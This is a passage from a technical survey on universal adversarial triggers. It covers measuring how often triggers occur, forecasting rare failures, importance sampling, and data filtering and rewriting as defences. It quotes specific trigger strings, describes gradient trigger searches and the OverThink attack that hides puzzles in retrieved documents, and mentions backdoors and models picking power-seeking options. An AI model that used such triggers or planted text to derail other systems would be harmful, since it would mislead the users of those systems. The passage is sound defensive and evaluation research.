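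A word contributes less to the trigger rate than its frequency suggests, because the model often gets texts containing it right. Suppose one hypothesis in 1,000 contains "nobody", one in ten of those is actually entailed, and the model labels nearly all of the entailed ones as contradictions. The word then contributes about one error per 10,000 inputs. This is far smaller than its effect in an attack, but about 10<sup>24</sup> times the probability of the random six-token string.

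### What a test without failures shows

The simplest way to estimate the trigger rate is to draw natural inputs at random, run the model on them and count the failures. If the rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent inputs is (1 − *r*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives the usual 95% upper bound:

r = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

A rate above this bound would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The table shows how many failures the bound allows if users send 100 million queries a day.

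| Queries tested without a failure | Upper bound on the trigger rate | Failures a day that the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 30 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

To show with this confidence that failures average at most one a day, a developer would have to test as many queries as users send in three days. The true rate may be lower, even zero. The bound assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If an automatic checker detects only half of them, the bound doubles.

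Sampling is an even weaker way to tell whether curation has helped. Suppose better data cut the trigger rate from one in a million to one in ten million. If a developer tests the old and new models on 100,000 queries each, there is a 90% chance that neither test finds a failure, so the two models look the same.

### Forecasting from a small sample

A plain count discards information about queries that nearly caused a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used that information to predict failures in much larger sets of queries than they had tested. A chat model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request on one occasion and comply on the next. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each query's elicitation probability:

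p(x) = Pr [ the model's answer to *x* shows the unwanted behaviour ]

When a model's output is random, an input *x* causes the behaviour with some probability *p*(*x*). The trigger set can then be defined as the inputs for which *p*(*x*) is above a threshold τ. Jones and colleagues call the share of queries above the threshold the "behavior frequency". If the queries come from ordinary use, this is the trigger rate.

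They convert each elicitation probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern:

ln Pr(ψ > s) = *a*s + *b*

This is a straight line with a negative slope *a*. Setting the probability to 1/*n* gives the score that one query in *n* exceeds:

Q(n) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

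The published formula has the wrong sign in front of *b*. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extend it to larger values of *n*.

In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is 1% (10<sup>−2</sup>) and the tenth highest is 0.01% (10<sup>−4</sup>). If the scores follow a straight line, the exponent shrinks by the same factor whenever *n* grows tenfold. Here it halves, from −4 to −2.

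| Query | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 10% | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 32% | Forecast |
| Top 1 in a million | 56% | Forecast |

At a 50% threshold, the forecast trigger rate is about one in 540,000. Counting failures in the same 1,000 queries would have shown only that the rate was probably below 3 in 1,000.

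Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. They mostly measured the probability of one specified sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than generating many answers. When they forecast behaviour frequencies from 1,000 queries, they missed by an average of 0.76 powers of ten, or a factor of about 6. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, missed by a factor of about 11,000, so typical queries evidently give little information about the worst ones.

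Another experiment is closer to ordinary use because nobody in it was trying to make the model fail. A model wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions developers use to set up an assistant for a particular job. The forecasts were of how often the assistant would choose a bad option in a multiple-choice question, such as an option that gives it more power. They were off by a factor of about 11, so if the forecast was one in a million, the true rate could be about one in 90,000 or one in 11 million.

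Failures can also occur when no query crosses the threshold. If each of 100 million queries has a one in 100 million chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk separately, and their forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

They tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, using queries written by models, and assumed that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. They suggest applying the method to live traffic, which would make that assumption more likely to hold.

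The forecast works only if the ten highest scores contain some sign of what happens further out, and an all-or-nothing trigger may give no such sign. For example, a model with a backdoor tied to ten random letters may have exactly the same elicitation probabilities on ordinary queries as a clean model, in which case the forecast will be the same for both. The method therefore suits behaviours that ordinary queries elicit to varying degrees, but it can miss an isolated trigger completely.

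### Estimating probabilities that sampling cannot reach

Instead of extending a trend, one can sample unusual inputs on purpose and then correct for having done so. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this approach, called importance sampling. If *p*(*x*) is now the probability of an input in ordinary use and *q*(*x*) its probability under the tester's own distribution, then

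Pr<sub>x∼p</sub> [ failure ] = E<sub>x∼q</sub> [ (p(x)/q(x)) · 1[failure on x] ]

where the last factor is 1 if the model fails on *x* and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose a model fails only when the first two tokens are both "!!", and that in ordinary use each of them is "!!" one time in 1,000, independently. The failure rate is one in a million. A tester who instead makes each of the two tokens "!!" half the time, independently, will see failures in about a quarter of the samples. The tester then weights each failure by (1/1,000)² / (1/2)², or four in a million. A quarter of that is one in a million, which matches the true rate. A few dozen samples give a decent estimate, whereas plain sampling would need millions.

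The tester first has to know which tokens to favour. Wu and Hilton used gradients to identify them, much as trigger searches do. One of their methods adjusts the probability of each token separately. Another changes an input one token at a time and is more likely to keep changes that bring the model closer to the unwanted output, so it can find combinations of tokens.

They also tried methods that don't need to find a failure. One runs the model on ordinary inputs and records its activations, the lists of numbers inside the network, just before it chooses an output. It splits each list into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns *n* real inputs into *n*² artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the unwanted output. A simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the unwanted output's score and the highest score of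 any output.

The experiments used very small language models, with one, two or four layers. The rare event was the model predicting a particular next token, with a true probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model. The table shows the typical factor by which the estimates were off, calculated from the mean squared errors that Wu and Hilton report on a logarithmic scale.

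| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve fitted to the gap | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, tokens separate | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

An error of a factor of 5 is good for a probability of one in a billion, but these numbers overstate how accurate the methods would be in practice. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula whose constants they had fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer who already knew such probabilities for a deployed model would have little need for an estimate.

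In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison on the same models without that adjustment. Importance sampling often found no failures for the rarest tokens, so its estimate was zero. Recombining activations avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest events.

Their own method breaks a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. It starts with a population of artificial activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the unwanted output, copies them with small random changes, and repeats this with a stricter cut-off. If one in ten is kept in each of nine rounds, the estimate is one in a billion. Its estimates were centred closer to the true values, but varied more from one token to the next. It did best or nearly best when overestimates and underestimates counted equally.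 When underestimates counted for much more, the method that recombines activations did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophic failure may reasonably prefer overestimates.

The biggest obstacle to estimating trigger rates is that importance sampling needs the exact value of *p*(*x*), and nobody knows the probability that a user will send a particular message. In these experiments the researchers drew every token independently, which gives strings of unrelated words. Wu and Hilton suggest using a generative model in place of the real source of inputs, but the estimate would then apply to text generated by the model, not to messages from real users. The methods that work on activations need only a sample of real inputs, not *p*(*x*).

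These methods also differ in whether they depend on finding a trigger. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. In principle, a similar estimator could give a model's trigger rate even if no search can find its triggers. On the small models, searching was more accurate in Wu and Hilton's comparison, but methods that work on activations did better in Parulekar and Liu's later one.

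### Triggers that read like English

Song and colleagues searched for triggers that people would not notice. They used a network that turns a list of random numbers into a sentence, and adjusted the numbers to make the sentence more likely to mislead a classifier. They kept the numbers close to their starting values because large changes produced poor English. From 256 starting points, they chose the trigger that best combined misleading the classifier with fluency.

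Adding "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" to positive film reviews lowered accuracy from 89.00% to 26.95%. Adding the three words "combined energy efficiency" to negative ones lowered it from 82.57% to 19.96%. Triggers from the older search by Wallace and colleagues lowered accuracy more at the same length, but they were easier to spot. When Song and colleagues asked people whether a text looked natural, 44% of the answers were yes for texts with the new triggers, 23% for texts with the older ones and 83% for texts without triggers.

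In this experiment, a "natural" trigger is one that a person is unlikely to find odd, but it can still be rare. Suppose that each word of fluent English has about a one-in-100 chance of following the words before it. A particular eight-word phrase then has a probability of about 10<sup>−16</sup> at any given starting place. With a billion messages a day and 100 starting places in each, it would appear about once in 270 years. Fluency helps an attacker get a trigger past a filter or a moderator, but it hardly makes a phrase of that length more common in ordinary input.

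By contrast, a typical three-word phrase would turn up 100,000 times a day at the same odds. "Combined energy efficiency" hardly ever appears in a film review, but people who review boilers might well write it. Song and colleagues found that their triggers still lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained on a different set of film reviews by 18 to 34 points. They did not test reviews of other kinds of products, where a phrase like this would be more common and more relevant to the verdict.

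The irrelevant sentences that Rajeev and colleagues added to maths problems, in an attack they call CatAttack, are closer to what people type. The researchers found them with an automated search in which one model rewrote problems until DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model related to R1, got them wrong. This worked for 574 of 1,618 problems, and 114 of those also misled R1. People then checked the rewritten problems and found that 40% no longer had the original meaning. From the rest, the researchers extracted three sentences that can follow any problem: the question about whether the answer could be around 175, advice to save a fifth of one's earnings, and a statement that cats sleep for most of their lives.

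According to the paper's summary, the sentence about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. But in the detailed results, the three triggers multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. If the results are listed in the order in which the paper introduces the triggers, the sentence about cats had no effect on R1, and it raised the error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's answers by only about a quarter.

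The rise in errors from 1.5% to 4.5% with all three triggers is also hard to interpret, because the model then had three chances to get each problem wrong. If 1.5% is the chance of an error in a single run, three runs without a trigger would produce at least one error on up to 4.4% of problems. Rajeev and colleagues calculated their baseline from ten runs per problem but don't make clear whether it accounts for the extra chances. The test had 225 problems, so 1.5% is three or four of them.

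Triggers had a larger effect on the length of the answers. With a trigger, 28% of R1's responses and 26% of those from OpenAI's o1 were more than one and a half times as long as without one. Some responses would be that much longer anyway, since reasoning models vary in how long they work on the same problem. Even when the answer was right, a user would notice the delay and the developer would pay for the extra computation.

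Irrelevant details that fit the problem do more harm. *DAGGER* (2026) added such details to maths problems in Bangla, and one standard model's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Reasoning models lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points and used about five times as many tokens as standard models. Details about people or things related to the subject of the question caused the most errors. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that similar details, each containing one number, also misled Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that a small reasoning model's attention to the irrelevant text was higher when its answers were wrong, meaning that those tokens had more weight in the calculation of the answer. This is consistent with the model using numbers it should ignore.

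The irrelevant details that lead a model to a wrong answer differ from problem to problem, so no universal trigger is involved. But people asking for help often include irrelevant facts, and if the unwanted behaviour is a wrong answer, every failure those facts cause adds to the trigger rate. A curator could remove all the universal triggers without reducing this part of the rate.

### Counting triggers in real messages

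None of these experiments measured how often triggers appear in real messages. Song and colleagues attached their triggers to benchmark texts, Rajeev and colleagues used a public collection of maths problems, and Jones and colleagues had models write the queries.

A developer with a log of user messages could measure more directly how often triggers occur. Searching the log for known trigger phrases takes little compute, and the developer can then run the model on the matching messages with and without the phrase. Suppose 20,000 of 100 million messages contain one of these phrases. The developer tests 1,000 of them, and in 50 the model fails only when the phrase is present. Scaled up to all 20,000, that is about 1,000 failures, or one in every 100,000 messages in the log.

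Because the list is incomplete, this is an estimate of the lower bound on the trigger rate. The failure rate in a random sample of the same log gives an upper bound. If the two are close, the known triggers account for most of the problem. If they are far apart, the developer can't tell whether there are many unknown triggers or the sample is too small. Removing a phrase can also change the correct answer, as it would with "nobody", so a person would have to check at least some of the failures.

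### Inputs that a sample of ordinary messages misses

A measured trigger rate may go out of date once somebody publishes a trigger, even if the dataset and the model stay the same. People can then copy a string that nobody would type by chance in trillions of years. If one query in a million contains the copied trigger, a service with 100 million queries a day receives it 100 times a day.

The definition of natural input excludes messages from people who copy a trigger to make the model fail. But a student might paste in an article about triggers and ask for a summary, and a teacher might use the sentence about cats in a lesson. These are ordinary users whose messages contain a trigger only because somebody published it.

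An average over all users can also hide a high rate in one group. If group *g* sends a share *w*<sub>g</sub> of the messages and has its own trigger rate *r*<sub>g</sub>, the overall rate is

r = Σ<sub>g</sub> *w*<sub>g</sub> r<sub>g</sub>

A group that sends 1% of messages and has a trigger rate of one in 1,000 adds only one in 100,000 to the overall trigger rate. A random test of 100,000 messages contains about 1,000 from that group. If none of the 100,000 fails, the upper bound on the trigger rate is 3 in 100,000 overall but 3 in 1,000 for the group.

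The group might share a language, a dialect or an occupation. Its members may routinely use words or strings that are rare in the developer's data, like the company file path that set off a planted backdoor. Testing the same number of queries from each group would give each the same bound, but the developer has to choose the groups in advance. The two studies of Bangla problems begin to cover one widely spoken language, but they don't show whether the same models would do better on the same problems in English.

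Many models also read text that the user did not write, such as web pages, emails and the output of other programs, so a model can encounter a trigger even when the user's request is ordinary. Some triggers look like pieces of web pages. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* lists "Email Cancel Send", which resembles a row of buttons, and attributes such triggers to unclean training data. Strings like these are common on web pages, so a model that reads the web could encounter such a trigger even if no attacker put it there.

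Reading more text also gives a trigger more chances to appear. If one page in 10,000 contains a trigger, an assistant that opens 50 pages per request reads at least one trigger in about 0.5% of requests. Anyone who can publish a page can also put a trigger on it deliberately. Rajeev and colleagues cite OverThink, an attack that hides time-consuming puzzles in documents that a model retrieves. It made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many tokens. To estimate a trigger rate for such a system, a developer has to sample from all the text the model reads, some of which may come from attackers even when every user is honest.

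### When a low rate is enough

A low trigger rate is enough when failures are accidental and each does limited harm. The expected harm is then the trigger rate times the number of queries times the harm per failure. If a shop's classifier sorts a million reviews a year and misfiles one in 100,000 because of a stray phrase, it makes ten such mistakes a year. The shop would gain little from a guarantee that no trigger exists.

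For severe failures, the same calculation requires trigger rates too low for any test to confirm. At 100 million queries a day, keeping the chance of even one failure in a year below 1% requires a trigger rate under about 3 in 10 trillion. Supporting that rate by plain sampling would take around ten trillion queries without a failure. Forecasting it from a smaller sample would mean extrapolating far beyond the three orders of magnitude that Jones and colleagues tested. A developer would therefore need protection against severe failures that works even when a trigger gets through, such as a separate check on the model's output.

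Protection against a deliberate attacker depends on how much work it takes to find one trigger that works. A low rate of triggers in ordinary input is not enough, because the attacker does not choose inputs the way ordinary users do. In the two-source mixture discussed earlier, making accidental triggers a thousand times rarer forced the attacker to write only seven more tokens.

Search results are equally poor evidence of how often triggers occur by accident. Jones and colleagues point out that optimising an input can find behaviour too rare to occur in practice, and can miss behaviour that does occur if the search covers the wrong kind of input. A developer who finds "zoning tapping fiennes" in an afternoon learns that the classifier is easy to attack, but learns almost nothing about how often it misclassifies honest reviews.

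## Filtering, rewriting and adding training text

Developers who want a model with fewer triggers can remove text from the training data, rewrite it or add more. Balancing a labelled dataset involves all three on a small scale, but a pretraining corpus has hundreds of billions of tokens and hardly any labels, so developers have to use cruder methods. Most researchers who tested these methods wanted to stop a model from producing harmful text, and few searched the finished model for new triggers.

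### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering text about dangerous biology out of the training data prevents a model from learning the subject. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with the filter and some without. They measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test about viruses and laboratory methods whose questions are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons.

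The filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms, which another model extracted from scientific papers on these subjects. The strong version discards every document that contains at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In the last phase of training, a weaker version passes the flagged documents to a small classifier, which keeps the harmless ones. That cut the share of documents removed in this phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

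On questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones about 34%, where guessing gives 25%. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on general tests. They then attacked the filtered models in several ways:

| Attack | Did the filtered models resist it? |
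|---|---|
| A universal string found by gradient search | Yes, better on average than models with the best safeguards added after pretraining |
| Sixteen solved questions in the prompt | Partly, but less well than models with those safeguards |
| Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of related papers | Yes, for up to 10,000 steps |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Yes |
| Direct changes to the numbers inside the network | Only when the model could not see the answer options |
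| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | No |
| Fine-tuning combined with such a passage | No, and neither did any other model tested |

The first attack in the table is a trigger search, which few studies of filtering include. But the string was meant for an unusual purpose, to make the model answer biology questions correctly, and no string can elicit facts that the model never learned.

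### Knowledge and tendencies

A model gives a useful harmful answer only if it tries to answer and also knows enough. Roughly,

P(useful harmful answer) = *a* × *k*

where *a* is the probability that the model tries to answer and *k* the probability that an attempt is correct. Suppose that a trigger raises *a* from 1% to 90%. If *k* is 60%, the attacker gets a useful answer 54% of the time. If filtering cuts *k* to 2%, this falls to 1.8%, although the trigger works exactly as well as before. An attacker who finds a suitable article and pastes it into the prompt can bring *k* back to 60%. (These numbers are invented, but the failure with a passage in the prompt follows this pattern.)

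Filtering out knowledge therefore shrinks the trigger set if the unwanted behaviour is giving correct instructions, but may leave it unchanged if the behaviour is trying to help with a harmful request. It doesn't help against the trigger "nobody" in SNLI, because a model needs no special knowledge to output "contradiction".

O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar distinction between knowledge and what they call propensities, such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for propensities, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. To test this, they attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models trained by another group, one of them on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. The filtered model resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered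 one, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful requests being answered.

Both models were fairly resistant to universal strings found by search. This is weak evidence because the search began with "Hello. I need some help." and ran for only five iterations. The models were also small, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that the results hold for large ones.

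*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators still produced unsafe pictures after training on a dataset from which a filter had removed everything unsafe. The filter may have missed some, or the artificial training pictures may have been the cause. The researchers therefore built a second clean dataset from 1.5 million real web images, and 23.1% of the outputs were still unsafe after training on it. Filtering hardly reduced image quality. Fine-tuning only on safe pictures made every version of the model less safe.

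*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether language models can likewise learn unsafe abilities from text that passed a filter. It also raises the question of how to filter subjects such as computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Fine-tuning sets need a different kind of filtering, because even harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. *DataShield* (2026) estimates this risk for each example and removes the riskiest fifth. In tests on 10,000 examples from two public instruction datasets, filtering reduced the success rate of attacks on the fine-tuned models, but some models were still much less safe than before fine-tuning. Removing a fixed share of the examples can't keep a model as safe as it was if the remaining examples also weaken its safety training.

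Developers' own filters often have other aims. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates to reduce memorisation, and filtering out explicit material and personal information. It leaves filters for particular harms to future work. *Open Technical Problems* adds that developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computation they used to remove it, so outsiders can hardly compare their results.

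### What filtering does to ordinary users

Discarding documents because of two words also removes a lot of harmless text. In one of the evaluations by O'Brien and colleagues, the word list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but 56% of the documents it caught were harmless. The list includes "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly". A parent might well ask a chatbot about microcephaly, a condition in which a baby's head is unusually small.

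Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to discard less text by filtering single tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and wanted the model to keep its knowledge of related subjects such as biology. A small classifier marks the medical tokens. It reads each document in both directions because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing, depending on the context. Training then either leaves the marked tokens in the text without teaching the model to predict them, or replaces them with a blank symbol.

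The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of biology ability, removing tokens reduced medical ability more than removing documents did. With the blank symbol, the largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 30th of the computation. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

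Undoing the filter was easier than those figures suggest. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the filtered models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model, and did the same to a model whose medical knowledge they had suppressed after pretraining. For the largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing this later suppression, and undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) overstates Rathi and Radford's results when it cites their study and *Deep Ignorance* for the claim that filtering takes "orders of magnitude" more fine-tuning to undo.

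The filtered models also gave nonsensical answers about medicine. One called bone cysts "a type of bacteria" and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". The experiment was meant to remove medical knowledge, but it shows how filtering can lower the trigger rate for one behaviour and raise it for another. If the unwanted behaviour is a confident false answer, every ordinary question about bone cysts may now belong to the trigger set.

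Further training can reduce this problem. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer general ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused general requests almost as often as medical ones. They think that a model trained without medical tokens can easily tell familiar from unfamiliar material, and that it needs only this distinction to refuse. The token-filtered model was worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so developers could not easily permit one and forbid the other.

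These refusal tests used plain questions, so a trigger might still switch the refusals off. An attacker would then get a useless answer about bone cysts.

### Tokens the model has hardly seen

Some triggers arise because the way a model splits text produces tokens that appear too rarely in its training data. Developers can find and remove almost all of these triggers.

Before training, developers build a vocabulary of tokens from a sample of text. A common method starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces. Frequent strings end up as single tokens, while rare ones remain in several pieces. The model has a vector for each token, which starts out random, and it learns to use a token as input only if that token appears in the training text.

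A token can go almost untrained when the vocabulary is built from one corpus and the model is trained on another. Suppose the sample used for the vocabulary includes a forum where one member's name appears 100,000 times, so the name gets its own token. The developers later drop the forum from the training corpus because its posts are worthless, and the name now appears three times in a trillion tokens. Its vector stays close to its random starting value. When a user types the name, the model receives a vector that it never learned to interpret.

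The best-known case is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own token in the vocabulary of OpenAI's early GPT models. When people asked one of the company's chat models to repeat the name, it answered "distribute". Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed automatic ways to detect such under-trained tokens. They looked for suspicious values in the models' weights, confirmed the candidates by prompting, and found under-trained tokens in a wide range of models.

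A token like this may produce erratic output instead of one chosen output, so it is not always a universal trigger in the strict sense. It still counts towards the trigger rate if the unwanted behaviour is a nonsensical answer. Each token may be very rare, but a vocabulary can contain many of them. If 300 such tokens each appear in one message in ten million, and never in the same message, they affect three messages in 100,000. A service that receives 100 million messages a day would get 3,000 affected messages daily.

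To avoid tokens that are too rare for the model to learn, developers can draw the sample used to build the vocabulary from the final training corpus. If a string occurs 1,000 times in a random 1% of the corpus, it should occur about 100,000 times in the whole. A string frequent enough to get its own token will then also be frequent enough for the model to learn. Developers who want to keep an old vocabulary can count how often each token occurs in the new corpus. They can then delete the rarest tokens, so that the strings split into smaller, familiar pieces, or add text that contains the rare tokens.

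Both remedies take little computation, because counting tokens needs only a tiny fraction of what training does. A developer can also test the result by trying every token in the vocabulary, whereas nobody can try every three-word trigger. For this narrow kind of failure, a developer could therefore come close to showing that no triggers remain. The test does not cover combinations of well-trained tokens, so "zoning", "tapping" and "fiennes" could each pass it and still form a trigger together.

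Filtering can also create under-trained tokens if the vocabulary is built first. O'Brien and colleagues reused the vocabulary of an earlier model, GPT-NeoX, and then discarded about a twelfth of their documents. Any biological term with its own token would have lost many of the texts it appeared in. Developers who plan to filter should therefore do so before building the vocabulary, then count again how often each token appears.

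### Rewriting text to make it more predictable

Rewriting keeps the subject in the training data and changes what the text says about it. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Robustifying Safety-Aligned Large Language Models through Clean Data Curation*, proposed a method that rewrites only harmless text. It tries to lower the text's perplexity (PPL), the measure of how hard a text is to predict. For a text of *n* tokens,

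PPL = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> ln p(x<sub>i</sub> | all earlier tokens) )

If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. At one half it is 2.

Liu and colleagues noticed that a chat model with safety training finds safe answers to dangerous questions more predictable than either ordinary or harmful answers. They reasoned that ordinary answers with low perplexity might strengthen the model's existing habits, and so act as a cheap substitute for expert-written safe answers. Their method, CTRL, works on pairs of questions and answers:

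1. Ask a language model to revise the answer from "an alternative perspective", using 25 different settings for how randomly it chooses words.
2. Discard revisions that have become much less readable or less helpful.
3. Keep the three with the lowest perplexity.
4. Revise those three again, for five rounds in all.

The readability check compares the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech with their order in sentences written by people. A language model rates helpfulness.

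CTRL was tested against two attacks. In the first, 5% of the training data was harmful questions with harmful answers, and the defender added an equal amount of rewritten text. In the second, the defender rewrote a quarter of the data before training, and an attacker then fine-tuned the finished model on 50 harmful examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully, for training sets of about 2,000 examples.

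| Model | Harmful training data, without CTRL | With CTRL | Harmful fine-tuning, without CTRL | With CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 81.5 | 23.5 | 95.2 | 43.1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 91.0 | 20.8 | 97.9 | 56.3 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 97.7 | 34.6 | 100 | 63.7 |
| ChatGLM, 6 billion | 93.0 | 28.8 | 100 | 83.5 |

The paper's summary reports a 71% reduction, which is the relative fall from 81.5% to 23.5%. The defence has a large effect against the first attack for every model. Its effect against the second varies, and Liu and colleagues found that larger amounts of harmful fine-tuning data overwhelmed the defence.

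The paper calls the first stage pretraining, but the models had already been pretrained, and most had also had safety training. A few thousand examples can't show how the method would affect a model trained from scratch on a real pretraining corpus, which can have hundreds of millions or even billions of documents. The method would also take a lot of computation at that scale, because it produces up to 325 revisions of each answer, with 25 in the first round and up to 75 in each later round.

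It is also unclear how much the low perplexity matters, because Liu and colleagues compared training with the rewritten text to training without it, not to training with the same amount of ordinary text. Another of their experiments suggests a simpler remedy, which is to include examples of safe answers to dangerous questions. With these examples and no CTRL, the first attack succeeded against Llama 3 20.9% of the time, slightly less often than with CTRL and no examples. Using both reduced this to 9.6%. The safe answers are harder to collect, which is the reason for seeking a substitute.

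These results don't show how rewriting affects triggers, because the test requests were plain questions without a trigger string. Rewriting may have little effect on a string like "zoning tapping fiennes", which has very high perplexity, because it makes the training text more predictable and so adds nothing that resembles such strings. Natural-sounding triggers are closer to the rewritten text, but nobody has tested whether rewriting weakens them.

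### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used rewritten text to pretrain a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5, using classifiers trained partly on about 10,000 examples that GPT-4 had labelled. A language model then rewrote unsafe passages to explain the harm. In one example, a web page with a postcard of a lynching in 1920 became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. The rewritten text totalled about 100 billion tokens.

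They turned the most harmful texts into dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses. To vary the dialogues, they replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names and occupations. They also added articles that conveyed the same lessons without dialogue. These and some other changes reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. The model kept its performance on standard tests but refused harmless requests somewhat more often.

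The figure covers several changes at once, so it doesn't show how much rewriting contributes. One of those changes was a marker that the researchers added to unsafe passages during training and could use later to steer the model away from similar text. O'Brien and colleagues ran the attacks described above on models from this project, but they compared an unfiltered model with one trained on filtered data. Their results are evidence against relying on filtering alone, but are less informative about the rewritten text and refusals.

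Refusal dialogues add examples of the right response to more kinds of harmful requests. A trigger can still push the model away from that response, depending on how well the training generalizes to requests that contain odd strings. Adding such strings to some of the dialogues would be a direct way to train the model to refuse those requests too.

Rewriting can also go wrong. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers about dangerous biology to contain false facts, then added the results to the last phase of training. They hoped that a misinformed model would be even safer than an ignorant one. The false papers gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and the models trained on them did better on several tests of dangerous biology. The researchers suspect that biology-related text helped the models guess answers without learning the facts.

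### Training on the attacks themselves

The most direct way to remove triggers by adding training text is to add text that contains them, with the correct label. Arockiaraj and colleagues did this for film reviews. They required triggers to follow common grammatical patterns, such as an adverb, an adjective and a noun, and used a language model to help rule out unnatural phrases. The resulting triggers cut accuracy to 4% on positive reviews and to 12% on negative ones, the latter with "wondrously radiant vitality".

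For the defence, they searched for triggers, added them to the start of reviews in the training data, retrained the classifier and searched again. They repeated this 100 times, which took about two hours. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in per cent when the attacker tries to get negative reviews classified as positive.

| Training data | Unaltered reviews | Reviews with triggers |
|---|---|---|
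| Original reviews | 82.47 | 3.04 |
| Originals, plus copies of which 60% had a trigger | 78.74 | 32.94 |
| Originals, plus copies that all had a trigger | 78.03 | 32.94 |
| Originals at first, then only reviews with a trigger | 83.88 | 48.83 |

The paper's table of results for the defence starts at 3%, so the gain is larger than the rise from 12% to 48% reported in the summary. The 12% seems to come from the separate experiment with natural-looking triggers. The best classifier still got more than half of the attacked reviews wrong.

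Searching for new triggers in every round is a better test than retraining once and trying the old triggers again. But the paper doesn't make clear whether the final 48.83% was measured with triggers found on the final classifier. It says the attacked test set was produced with the search by Wallace and colleagues, so the same type of search was apparently used for training and testing. A different search might find more effective triggers. Training could also have made the classifier's gradients less useful for finding triggers without removing its weaknesses, as happened with the image classifiers trained on optimised datasets.

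All the triggers were at the start of the review. The best version of the classifier was trained first on the original reviews, then only on reviews with a trigger. Like the retrained SNLI model, it may just have learned to give less weight to the opening words.

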